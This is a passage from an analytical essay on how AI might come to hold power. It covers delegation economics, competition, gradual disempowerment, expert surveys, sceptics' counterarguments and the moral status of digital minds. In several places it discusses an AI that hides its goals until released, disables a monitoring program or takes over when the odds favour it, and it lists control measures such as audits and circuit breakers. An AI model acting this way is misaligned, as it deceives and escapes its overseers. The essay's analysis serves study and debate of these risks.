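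The people who work beside the machine do need encouragement to gather information. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to a firm with an AI system and a human employee. In their version, the AI picks the owner's preferred option whenever it can identify it. The employee has different aims, like a lorry driver who would rather take a route through a friend's town to have lunch there. The owner still needs the employee for cases in which the AI has no answer. But an employee who expects the AI to make most of the decisions has less reason to gather information, and may stop paying attention.

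A mediocre AI can therefore be worse than none. Suppose an employee working alone always finds an option that gives the owner 0.9 of the best payoff. The owner then brings in an AI that identifies the best option 30 percent of the time, and gives it the final say. Under the paper's simplest assumptions about effort, the employee now finds such an option only 70 percent of the time, and the owner's payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.741. On these assumptions, the owner does better without any AI until it can identify the best option about 89 percent of the time. After that, she should give it the final decision immediately, because she would never do best by having the AI advise and the employee decide.

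If the employee's effort hardly changes when the AI improves, and the AI is still fairly weak, it is best used as an adviser. If effort changes a lot, the owner may even prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works hard to keep it from making the decision. Athey and colleagues call the biased kind "antagonistic AI".

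Neither group of economists fitted its model to data, so records of how programmers supervise coding agents, or of how people use advice from chatbots, are a better guide to what people do. But the example shows that people might hand over authority late and all at once. If so, a long period in which people kept the important decisions for themselves would be poor evidence that they would continue to do so.

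### Competition

A doctor working alone can check more than is worthwhile, out of conscience or professional pride, but a hospital that competes for money and patients has less freedom to do so. If checking costs 0.02 per case and gains 0.0145, a hospital that keeps checking does slightly worse than one that stops, and the difference adds up over many thousands of patients.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will act on AI systems. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as things vary and pass on their traits, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems will meet these conditions, he argues, as companies and armies try out many of them, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. In his view, organisations that let AI systems act with little supervision would outcompete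 those that waited for a human. He also expects selection to favour systems that deceive people and seek power for themselves.

The argument about supervision is more convincing than the argument about selfishness. Farmers have made cattle docile through thousands of years of selective breeding, and customers will likewise prefer AI systems that do as they are told, to the extent that they can tell which ones do. Hendrycks's worry about deception applies where they can't, because selection then favours whatever looks obedient. But authority could move to machines even if every system were obedient, because competition puts owners who closely supervise their systems at a disadvantage.

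Competition does not get rid of all supervision, either. When *α* is low, a hospital that checks its machine will outperform one that doesn't. Competition removes only the checks that cost an organisation more than they save it, but some of the harm from going without those checks may fall on other people. If a lender's machine wrongly refuses a thousand good borrowers, the lender loses a little profit, but some of the borrowers lose their homes. Firms can even more easily ignore the effect on human influence in general, because no single firm's decision changes that influence much.

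In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe the possible combined effect of these decisions. They argue that large institutions serve people reasonably well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because the institutions need human labour, thought and cooperation to function. AI could remove that need.

Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they compete to sell things that workers want. If AI did most of the work, people would earn a smaller share of income, and more production might go to serving other firms and their machines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described a company in which AI systems fill every job. Such a company would need people only as owners and customers.

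Culture also depends on people, because ideas have mostly had to spread through human minds, and those that ruined their believers tended not to last. AI systems could write stories, recommend them and be many of the companions people discuss them with, which would weaken this check on harmful ideas.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse. A state that drew its revenue from automated industry and enforced its laws with machines would have less reason to fear or educate its citizens.

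Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would worsen one another. Firms that no longer needed workers could spend money lobbying for laws that suited them, and AI-made culture could lead voters to accept this. People would then lose influence in all three areas at once and would struggle to use their influence in one to regain it in another. This could happen without any AI system behaving badly. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish systemic risks in this way from the risks of misuse or of machines with the wrong goals.

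The strength of this argument depends on whether votes and property rights would keep working once institutions no longer needed people's labour. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend a great deal on them, so people can be influential without being economically necessary. But pensioners live among younger people who love them, expect to grow old themselves, and still do the work on which the state depends. If almost nobody's work were necessary, it is much harder to say what would protect the vote. Many governments funded by oil revenue rather than by their citizens' work have found it easy to ignore those citizens.

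### Authority that machines earn

People might also give machines authority because the machines had performed well. A hospital lets a junior doctor treat patients under supervision, then alone, and eventually puts her in charge of others. If a machine had a better record than any of the hospital's doctors, it would seem odd not to increase its authority in the same way, and patients would die as a result. On this view, people who want a human to keep the final decision have to explain why human control is worth those deaths.

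Some proposals would make this process explicit. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) sets out a policy in which an organisation continuously adjusts an AI's authority as it learns from the results, whereas older theories of organisation would fix that authority in advance. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, takes a similar approach. The company expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour improves, but it regards giving them irrevocable high-stakes power as a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution.

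A machine's good record is reassuring only about cases like those it has already handled. If it handles 3,000 cases without a serious failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand similar cases. That rate would be excellent for prescribing antibiotics but far too high for running a nuclear arsenal, where the most important case may also be unlike any that came before. A perfect record could also come from a system that behaves well while it makes its plans, as in Bostrom's scenario.

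Machine decisions may also look most legitimate where people are least able to check them. People can see whether a machine's rain forecast was right, so its mistakes soon damage its reputation. But when a machine chooses between two economic policies, nobody sees what the other policy would have done, so people have little evidence on which to object to the choice.

The doctor's model shows how this could happen. Suppose the drug the machine ranks highest is either exactly the one she would want or useless to her, so that *α* is how often they agree. She overrules the machine only when both have the facts and they disagree. With the original numbers, this happens in 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 of cases, or fewer than one in a hundred, so the machine seems to the hospital's board to hardly ever make a mistake.

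In one of two other hospitals, *α* is 0.9 and the doctor finds the right answer herself in half of all cases. In the other, *α* is 0.5 and the doctor finds it in a tenth of cases. Both doctors overrule the machine in 4.75 percent of cases, so a regulator who looked only at how often doctors disagreed with their machines would think the two machines equally good, although the second recommends a useless drug half the time.

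One option is to judge machines on a random sample of cases that experts investigate fully, however long it takes. Another is to have machines argue against each other. *Behavioural feasible set* describes earlier economic work by Dewatripont and Tirole, in which advocates on each side give selective information but the losing party's right to appeal keeps them in check. An AI built to find fault with another AI might provide a similar check for a doctor who could not find the faults herself. This would work badly if both systems had learned the same mistakes from the same data, and would not help where nobody can ever establish the right answer.

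### Whether people could take it back

The most obvious objection is that people can delegate work without submitting to those who do it, as they routinely do with pilots, accountants and plumbers. *Behavioural feasible set* describes standard theories of delegation as assuming that an organisation sets the limits of what others may decide for it, and can change them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path from delegation to permanent disempowerment into three steps. AI systems must acquire authority over important decisions, people must lose meaningful control as a result, and they must then lose every realistic way to regain it. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that machines now make most lending decisions would not show whether banks could return to human loan officers. People may still have effective rights to decide,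 alternatives to the machine, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

The best reply is that taking authority back is difficult and can become more so. Aghion and Tirole consider what they call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without asking permission and the boss can stop him afterwards at some loss. The boss then intervenes only when the mistake is worse than that loss, as when a legislature impeaches a president. Suppose a hospital could replace its bed-allocation system for £100,000 in the first year, while its doctors still remember how to do the job, but for £5 million in the tenth. The board would put up with a much worse system in the tenth year than in the first.

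Loss of skill makes this worse, because people who no longer do a job find it harder to judge how well a machine does it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) builds a theory on this point. In this theory, institutions treat human judgement as slow and expensive, so they use less of it. They then lose the expertise to question the machines, which makes further delegation look sensible. People still vote and approve budgets, but the real choices happen elsewhere. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to a level it can't recover from in 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as formal rights to contest decisions, only delay this to between 25 and 35 years.

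Those numbers deserve little weight, because they come from a short workshop paper that has no measurements of real institutions, and Sahoo's equations assume that the different kinds of decline reinforce each other. The remedies he proposes also count against his pessimism. He would protect the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term, and he would require human deliberation on the most important decisions, even though it is slower, so that people stay in practice. Airlines could likewise keep pilots in practice by having them switch off the autopilot for more of the climb and descent. If governments can adopt such rules while they still have the capacity, the decline is not inevitable.

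Governments could also require every hospital to check its machine, so that checking puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. Liability can work as well. Suppose courts made a hospital pay a penalty equal to the value of the best treatment whenever it approved a useless drug. With the original numbers, the value of checking would rise from 0.0145 to 0.024 per case. A hospital that had stopped checking because it cost 0.02 would then have a reason to resume.

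Rules like these apply only within one country, and a country that imposed them might fear falling behind one that didn't. Owners have trouble acting together even within a single company. If a hundred people own equal shares in the doctor's hospital, each gets only a hundredth of the benefit of investigating its machine, so each may leave the job to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that spreading ownership like this often increases a subordinate's real authority, though having more owners can sometimes improve monitoring.

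The objection refutes the view that handing over decisions is enough by itself to make people powerless. It is weaker against the claim that people could gradually lose control while keeping all their current rights. To prevent that, people would need to maintain working alternatives to the machine, and keep paying for them during the years when the machine seemed to be doing well.

### How experts rate the danger

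*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. One of the risks was loss of human agency, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control, in ways that might leave people disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or less able to think for themselves. Of the experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk.

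Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks, so its average severity was at most 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even supposing that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks, the experts gave it a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as the global collapse of democracy.

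Even 5 percent is high for a change that is supposed to happen gradually. But the panel were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues caution that such specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters. The survey's design could also have led the panel to underestimate this risk, because five years is a short time for institutions to lose the ability to work without machines, and a million people slowly losing their say is harder to picture than a million deaths from a weapon.

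The experts gave competitive dynamics, the risk that rival developers or states would rush out unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49, tied for the highest of any risk. They estimated that practical measures would reduce its chance of causing a catastrophe from about 17 percent to 7 percent, one of the largest reductions in the study. This gives some support to the view that people could coordinate, although highly rated risks also had more room to fall.

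The panel rated the concentration of power in the hands of those who own or control AI as a more severe risk, at least until 2030, than people in general losing agency to machines. They gave this concentration of power an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and 11 percent even with practical measures.

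## The case that capability alone does not bring power

A more capable machine need not be powerful itself if the people who own AI gain the power, as the experts in that survey feared. Sceptics also object that the claim that capability brings power is true only by definition, that being clever is different from wanting to dominate, and that power depends on much besides ability.

These objections support different conclusions. If clever machines have no wish to dominate, they may never try to gain power. If power depends on resources, allies and institutions, AI is likely to gain it slowly, and people might use that time to keep control. The objection about owners implies that AI will bring enormous power, but that humans will hold it. The objection about definitions rules out one bad reason for expecting AI to be powerful, but better reasons remain.

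### When intelligence means success

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the point and adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

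The example clearly shows how Russell's and Carlsmith's meanings of "intelligence" differ, since people who predict superintelligence usually imagine something more like a brilliant scientist than a more successful Stalin.

A defender of Patel's original definition could reply that it concerns the success we should expect from someone in a given position. To compare Stalin with a physicist, we would have to imagine them starting with the same money, friends and job. Stalin might still do well, but he would no longer come first just because he ruled the Soviet Union. This reply keeps the definition usable, but it also means that ability and position are separate sources of power, and we have to find out how much each contributes.

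Patel thinks position matters more than capability. In his view, Trump is powerful because he has a lot of authority in a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give the wrong impression of how people gain power, because their designers made them to reward little besides strategic reasoning.

Patel doubts that training AI systems on economically valuable tasks such as coding is producing machines with a politician's skills and drives, though he doesn't deny that such machines are possible. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could work together. Companies would have good reasons to train such a system, since it would be excellent at sales and negotiation.

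Patel points out that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but that having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking everyone. This is still consistent with much of the claim that more intelligent AI systems would gain power. Outcompeting people is also not very different from outthinking them, because a firm wins customers partly by thinking harder than its rivals about prices and suppliers.

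Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that much of the argument for an AI catastrophe applies equally well to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power, and can do things far beyond any individual, yet people have more or less kept them under control. She recognises that this may be because corporations consist of people. An accountant, for example, can refuse to falsify the books or take them to a newspaper. The automated firms Patel expects would have no such accountant, so the comparison is much less reassuring about them.

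### Ability without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have both argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans want status and dominance because those desires helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Machines did not evolve this way, so on this view they would want to dominate only if somebody built the desire into them.

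Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't include a desire to rule. The usual reply is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that a machine could seek power as a means to some other goal. Grace illustrates this with a range of thermostats. A simple one switches the heating on and off, and a better one also controls the windows. The most extreme one keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. It never stops looking for ways to control the temperature, though it gets no pleasure from its empire.

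Grace doubts that most goals would lead an AI system to attempt a takeover. She gives the example of her own wish for some good romance. Controlling the universe would probably help, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that she finds the idea laughable. A takeover might be easier for an AI system, but it would have to be easy enough to be a better option than more ordinary ways of achieving the system's goals.

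Suppose a system could achieve 90 percent of its aims legally, and that a takeover would achieve all of them if it succeeded and none if it failed. The system should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. If it could achieve only 10 percent legally, any chance above 10 percent would be enough. People can therefore discourage takeovers by making them likely to fail, and by building systems that can get most of what they want without one. The first method becomes less reliable as systems become more capable. Neither method does much to prevent smaller acts, such as gaining control of an extra computer or disabling a monitoring program, which risk less and may be worthwhile to the system even when a takeover isn't.

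Grace also thinks that many goals would be too short-term to be broadly scoped in Bales's sense. She doubts that companies would want relentless systems, since employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She imagines an AI that plans and forecasts for Walmart but never considers manipulating everybody's brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way. One reader who commented on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a copy of her essay, was less confident that people would hold back, and expected the rewards of outcompeting rivals to be so large that someone would set AI systems to improve themselves.

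Developers might also fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. According to *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026), developers can only grow and shape modern AI systems. Unlike with traditional software, they cannot specify what these systems will want or verify what they will do. If so, a system might seek power even if its developers chose not to build in a desire for it.

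Grace is more hopeful about training. AI systems that learned to draw human faces from examples almost never leave out the nose, and she thinks systems might learn human values equally well. The exception would be a system that hid its real goals until its trainers released it, as in Bostrom's scenario. A missing moral value could also be harder to notice than a missing nose, because it might not show until the system had a chance to act against that value.

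### Friction, standing and trust

A system that did want power would have to gain it among people who could resist or mislead it. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus gives the example of Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely in secret and depended on a chain of informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Although he controlled a powerful state, he badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called this kind of resistance from the world "friction", and Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans encounter it.

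People might also cheat an AI, much as Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trigger higher fares from the software that manages them. Elkus acknowledges that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. Friction would also hamper anyone trying to stop an AI, and a system that could use copies of itself as informants might receive fewer flattering lies, at least if the copies shared its goals.

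Grace lists intelligence as just one of the things that help people gain power, along with others such as money, social standing, allies, obvious trustworthiness and not facing discrimination. She knows of no reason to think that greater intelligence would eventually outweigh a lack of all the others. What a person can do today depends heavily on whether others employ, pay and listen to them. An AI system might contribute more to technology than any human genius but receive no wages, own nothing and have no vote. The proceeds would go to its owners. It might covertly gain a little influence, for example by writing advertisements that also served its own aims, but that would be a slow way to become powerful.

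Grace also thinks people may overestimate AI's advantage by comparing it with humans who don't use AI tools. An AI art system would work much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 using the AI tools then available. If a person with good software does a job nearly as well as an independent AI system, employers who can't be sure of the system's aims have a reason to choose the person.

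Carlsmith noted that a lone AI would also have to compete with organisations. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. We shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to build better weapons alone. But this objection is no longer persuasive if there are enough copies of the AI. Grace says that systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations could probably take over the world.

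Most of the other obstacles on Grace's list last only as long as people maintain them. Employers can start to trust a machine, and lawmakers can let it own property. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems own nothing and have almost no say, but are very persuasive speakers. In that world, there would be a constant risk that people would willingly give them power because they claimed to be a suffering, oppressed minority. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at coordinating and at using what humanity already knows. Her arguments therefore mainly show that AI would gain power more slowly than many people fear. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could be nearly certain of it.

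### From invention to adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new laws or a different way of organising work. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up the other stages much. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars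 improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round of practice had to be safe enough for real roads.

Better AI cannot remove all these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a September 2025 guide to their argument that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems. They therefore predict that AI will affect society slowly even if capabilities keep advancing quickly.

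Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they too trace humanity's power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains. Growing capability might make AI systems more powerful, and that power might lead to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will become powerful, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

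They don't think this means having a human approve every decision. Like the economists, they expect the human either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less careful competitor. They recommend methods from safety engineering and computer security. Applied to the hospital's bed-allocation system, some of them might work like this:

| Method | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Experts test the system before the hospital installs it, and again every few months |
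| Monitoring | An alarm calls a doctor when the rankings start to look unusual |
| Fail-safe | If the system breaks down, the ward follows a simple written rule |
| Circuit breaker | The system stops if it turns away more than a set number of patients in an hour |
| Least privilege | The system can read test results but cannot change them or order drugs |

None of these requires the doctor to understand every ranking, but someone has to choose the limits and notice when they are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control. They think companies will adopt it mainly to make money, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. They also acknowledge that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, neglected safety when the harm fell on other people, and that regulation had to stop them. They exclude military AI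 from their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about power.

The plan also depends on machines not being able to talk people out of using these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't think much can be learned about this from a test in which people give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. Their prediction is so narrow that machines could become far better than people at changing opinions or raising money without proving it wrong. Those abilities might be enough to win a vote on whether to keep the controls.

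Critics question whether companies are as careful as the argument requires. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points to a major website that released an untested update of its AI, which then called itself "MechaHitler". Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about high-stakes uses such as medicine, where regulators are stricter, so this incident doesn't refute them. But it does show that AI can reach a huge audience without going through any of the slow stages.

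*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that gradual effects wouldn't make AI easy to control. This criticism is stronger, because people could also be disempowered gradually. A hospital that adopts AI slowly has time to set up audits and alarms, but its doctors may meanwhile forget how to allocate beds.

Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption, because attackers don't have to reorganise a company to do harm. They rely instead on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, governments could pay for AI-assisted searches for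 weaknesses in the computers of hospitals and power grids. Programs that find software flaws on a superhuman scale have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far done little to improve resilience.

An AI system trying to seize power would be in the attackers' position. Slow adoption means people give AI power more slowly, but it would do little to stop a system that broke into computers instead of being installed on them. Stopping it would take resilience and strict limits on access, and both depend on the "normal" policymaking that the two men say the United States does badly.

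They also do not deny that AI is becoming more capable. In another post from May 2026, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. In their original essay, they decline to predict what comes after the advanced AI they describe. The essay therefore gives reasons to expect a long period of human control but does not show that this control would be permanent.

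### Power for the owners

If people keep control of AI, a few of them may hold most of that control. James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, thinks talk of superintelligence hides this. In his Noema Magazine essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that executives who warn of an AI apocalypse while racing to build AI make themselves seem indispensable, and that the warnings help them raise money and avoid democratic oversight.

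Meanwhile, he writes, companies already use AI to control people. Amazon uses handheld devices to direct its warehouse workers' routes and monitor their breaks. The devices greatly affect a worker's day, but Amazon holds the power, since it could change the software at any time. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly describes existential risk as a distraction from corporate surveillance and the extreme concentration of computing power. People could also keep power over Patel's automated firms, since a company with no human workers can still have human shareholders.

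A prediction that suits the people making it should be checked, but it may still be true. Butler, Turing and Wiener made similar predictions and had no AI companies to promote. *Humanity in the Age of AI* also argues that nobody observed sustained self-improvement or autonomous strategic awareness in AI systems between 2023 and 2025. Such evidence can go out of date quickly, but the argument about owners doesn't depend on it. People can worry both about Amazon's power over its workers and about whether Amazon will always be able to control its machines.

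It is less clear whether the owners would keep that power. *Control Inversion*, a paper by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, warns that increasingly capable AI systems will absorb power from humans rather than grant it to them (as described in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). Ownership gives shareholders formal authority over a company's AI, but they keep real authority only if they can tell what it is doing and can replace it without great loss. Amazon can easily do both with a handheld device, but it might not be able to with a system that ran the whole company.

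O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI shows how an owner or a board could lose control in this way. In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it was OpenAI's main funder and supplier of computing, and it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned and board members resigned. The board had the right to dismiss Altman but failed because too many people depended on him, although O'Sullivan concludes that money decided the matter. If a company came to depend on an AI system as heavily as OpenAI did on Altman, its board might find the system just as hard to dismiss.

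## Whether superior intelligence earns rights or a right to rule

A board might be unable to dismiss an AI system that its company depended on, but this wouldn't show that the system deserved to stay. Some people think it might deserve to if it were far more intelligent than anyone on the board. They could mean that its interests would matter more than a human's, which is a claim about moral status, or that humans ought to obey it, which is a claim about authority.

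### Whether cleverer beings matter more

Most people think that a cat matters more than a rock and a person more than a cat. A simple explanation is that the more a being's mind can do, the more the being matters. Superhuman AI would then matter more than we do. But this explanation also implies that clever people matter more than slow ones, and hardly anyone believes that.

One way to avoid this result is to treat personhood as a threshold, as the philosopher Allen Buchanan does in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On the view he favours, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer for its own actions, and all persons have the same status, however well or badly they reason. Buchanan was writing about enhanced humans, but his argument applies equally to machines. An AI system with this capacity would be a person, and one that reasoned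 a thousand times better would have the same status. Buchanan grants that a higher status we can't imagine might exist, but he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody describes what would qualify a being for it.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that human equality is consistent with two kinds of threshold for moral status. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in ability changes a being's status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds to sort students into classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but one who improved enough would move to the advanced class. Humans might all have equal status only because the differences between them are moderate, and a superintelligent being might have a higher status.

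People already think it wrong to sacrifice one person for another's benefit, so it is hard to see what this higher status would consist of. Agar takes an answer from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argues that protection against being sacrificed comes in degrees. For example, most people would accept the deaths of a few workers at a nuclear power plant if nothing else could save a nearby town. If it took a thousand lives to justify sacrificing a human, it might take a million to justify sacrificing a being of higher status.

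Agar also thinks such beings are probably possible. We already know of three levels of status: rocks have none, sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no obvious upper limit, so he expects a fourth level above ours. He suggests we can't describe it because anyone who fully understood the reasoning that set these beings apart could do it, and would therefore be one of them. He thinks we should defer to their sincere judgement about status, much as weak mathematics students defer to strong ones.

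Three levels of moral status, those of rocks, sheep and persons, are not much evidence for a fourth. Each known step up also seems to involve a new kind of capacity. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can also answer for their actions. A mind that was only much better at what humans already do might not take another such step. Letting the more intelligent party decide how much its own interests counted would also be risky, because people would have no independent way to tell whether it was sincere.

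Agar thinks it would be wrong to create these beings, even assuming they would treat humans exactly as humans deserved. People now do painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and they would not give a monkey priority over a human for the treatment. If humans no longer had the highest status, similar treatment of humans might be justified. Agar concludes that we should avoid this risk, since we have no duty to create beings whose needs would come before ours.

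In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that any being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests, and that equal interests deserve equal consideration, however intelligent the being is. He quoted Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, as saying that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people or their property. On Singer's view, a superintelligent machine's pain would matter as much as equally bad pain in a person or a pig. A machine that could not feel anything would have no claim to moral consideration, however intelligent it was.

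Intelligence can still matter indirectly on this view, because it affects which interests a being has. Someone who has planned the next thirty years may lose more by dying than an animal that lives from day to day.

### Stronger claims without higher status

Equal consideration does not guarantee humans an equal share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, distinguish a *super-patient*, which has higher moral status than humans, from a *super-beneficiary*, which gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. They focus on super-beneficiaries because these could have very strong claims even if no being can have higher moral status than a human.

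A digital mind that could feel might become a super-beneficiary by running so fast that it experienced thousands of years of life in one calendar year. It might also enjoy far more intense pleasures than ours. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal makes nearly as much difference. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance. If wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, they could also build a mind whose only wish was already satisfied, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

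Few of these advantages have much to do with intelligence. A fairly unintelligent machine that felt great pleasure could have a stronger claim to electricity than a highly intelligent one that felt little.

Digital minds might also have strong claims because there could be so many of them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which adds up to 120 months of digital life. If a month of digital life were as good as a month of human life, giving the energy to the digital minds would produce 120 times as much wellbeing.

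*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper fails to distinguish claims that are stronger individually from claims that are stronger only as a group. The difference matters if we doubt that claims should be added up. Suppose a power shortage leaves only enough electricity either to keep alive one human patient, whose claim has a strength of 10,000, or to supply some digital minds.

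| What the digital minds would lose | Strength of each claim | Total | Who wins if claims add up | Who wins if we compare individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million minds would each miss a pleasant minute | 0.1 | 100,000 | The digital minds | The patient |
| 120 minds would each die | 10,000 | 1,200,000 | The digital minds | Nobody: the claims are equal |
| One super-beneficiary would die | 50,000 | 50,000 | The super-beneficiary | The super-beneficiary |

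If we add the claims up, the patient in the top row dies so that a million minds can each have a pleasant minute. Many people find this absurd and would rather compare individuals one at a time, so that the patient wins however many minds there are. But this method helps the patient much less in the other rows. In the middle row, a lottery that gave every individual an equal chance would save the patient one time in 121. In the bottom row, the patient isn't competing with a crowd, so there are no combined claims to discount.

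Never adding claims up is also a problem, because it gives no reason to save five drowning people rather than one. A compromise is to count numbers only when the claims are of similar strength. We would then save the five, and the patient's claim would outweigh the million pleasant minutes, but not the claims of the 120 minds that would die.

Under simple utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible, humans should give everything to the super-beneficiaries and die out if they are no longer useful. Most people reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that more ordinary principles would also cause trouble. Suppose a country of 50 million people shares £1 trillion a year equally among its residents, so that each gets £20,000. If 950 million digital minds then qualify for the payment, each resident gets £1,000. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but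 a human couldn't live on it. Under equal voting, the digital minds would also have 95 percent of the votes. They would control the government because they had equal rights and could multiply, whether or not they were more intelligent than humans.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that privileging humans over digital minds might resemble racial supremacy, but they think some restrictions on digital minds could be fair. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how often they did it. If people could copy themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with their copies. The same rules could apply to digital minds without treating them as inferior.

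Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. If digital minds made the economy 100,000 times larger, humans would still have ten times as much as they have now. The agreement would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it, though they also ask whether it would be wrong to design a mind to consent.

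Intelligence would give a machine higher moral status only if status depends on mental ability and keeps rising as ability passes the human level. A machine can have a claim based on wellbeing only if it is capable of wellbeing. Many small claims outweigh a large one only if it is right to add them up.

### Authority as a service

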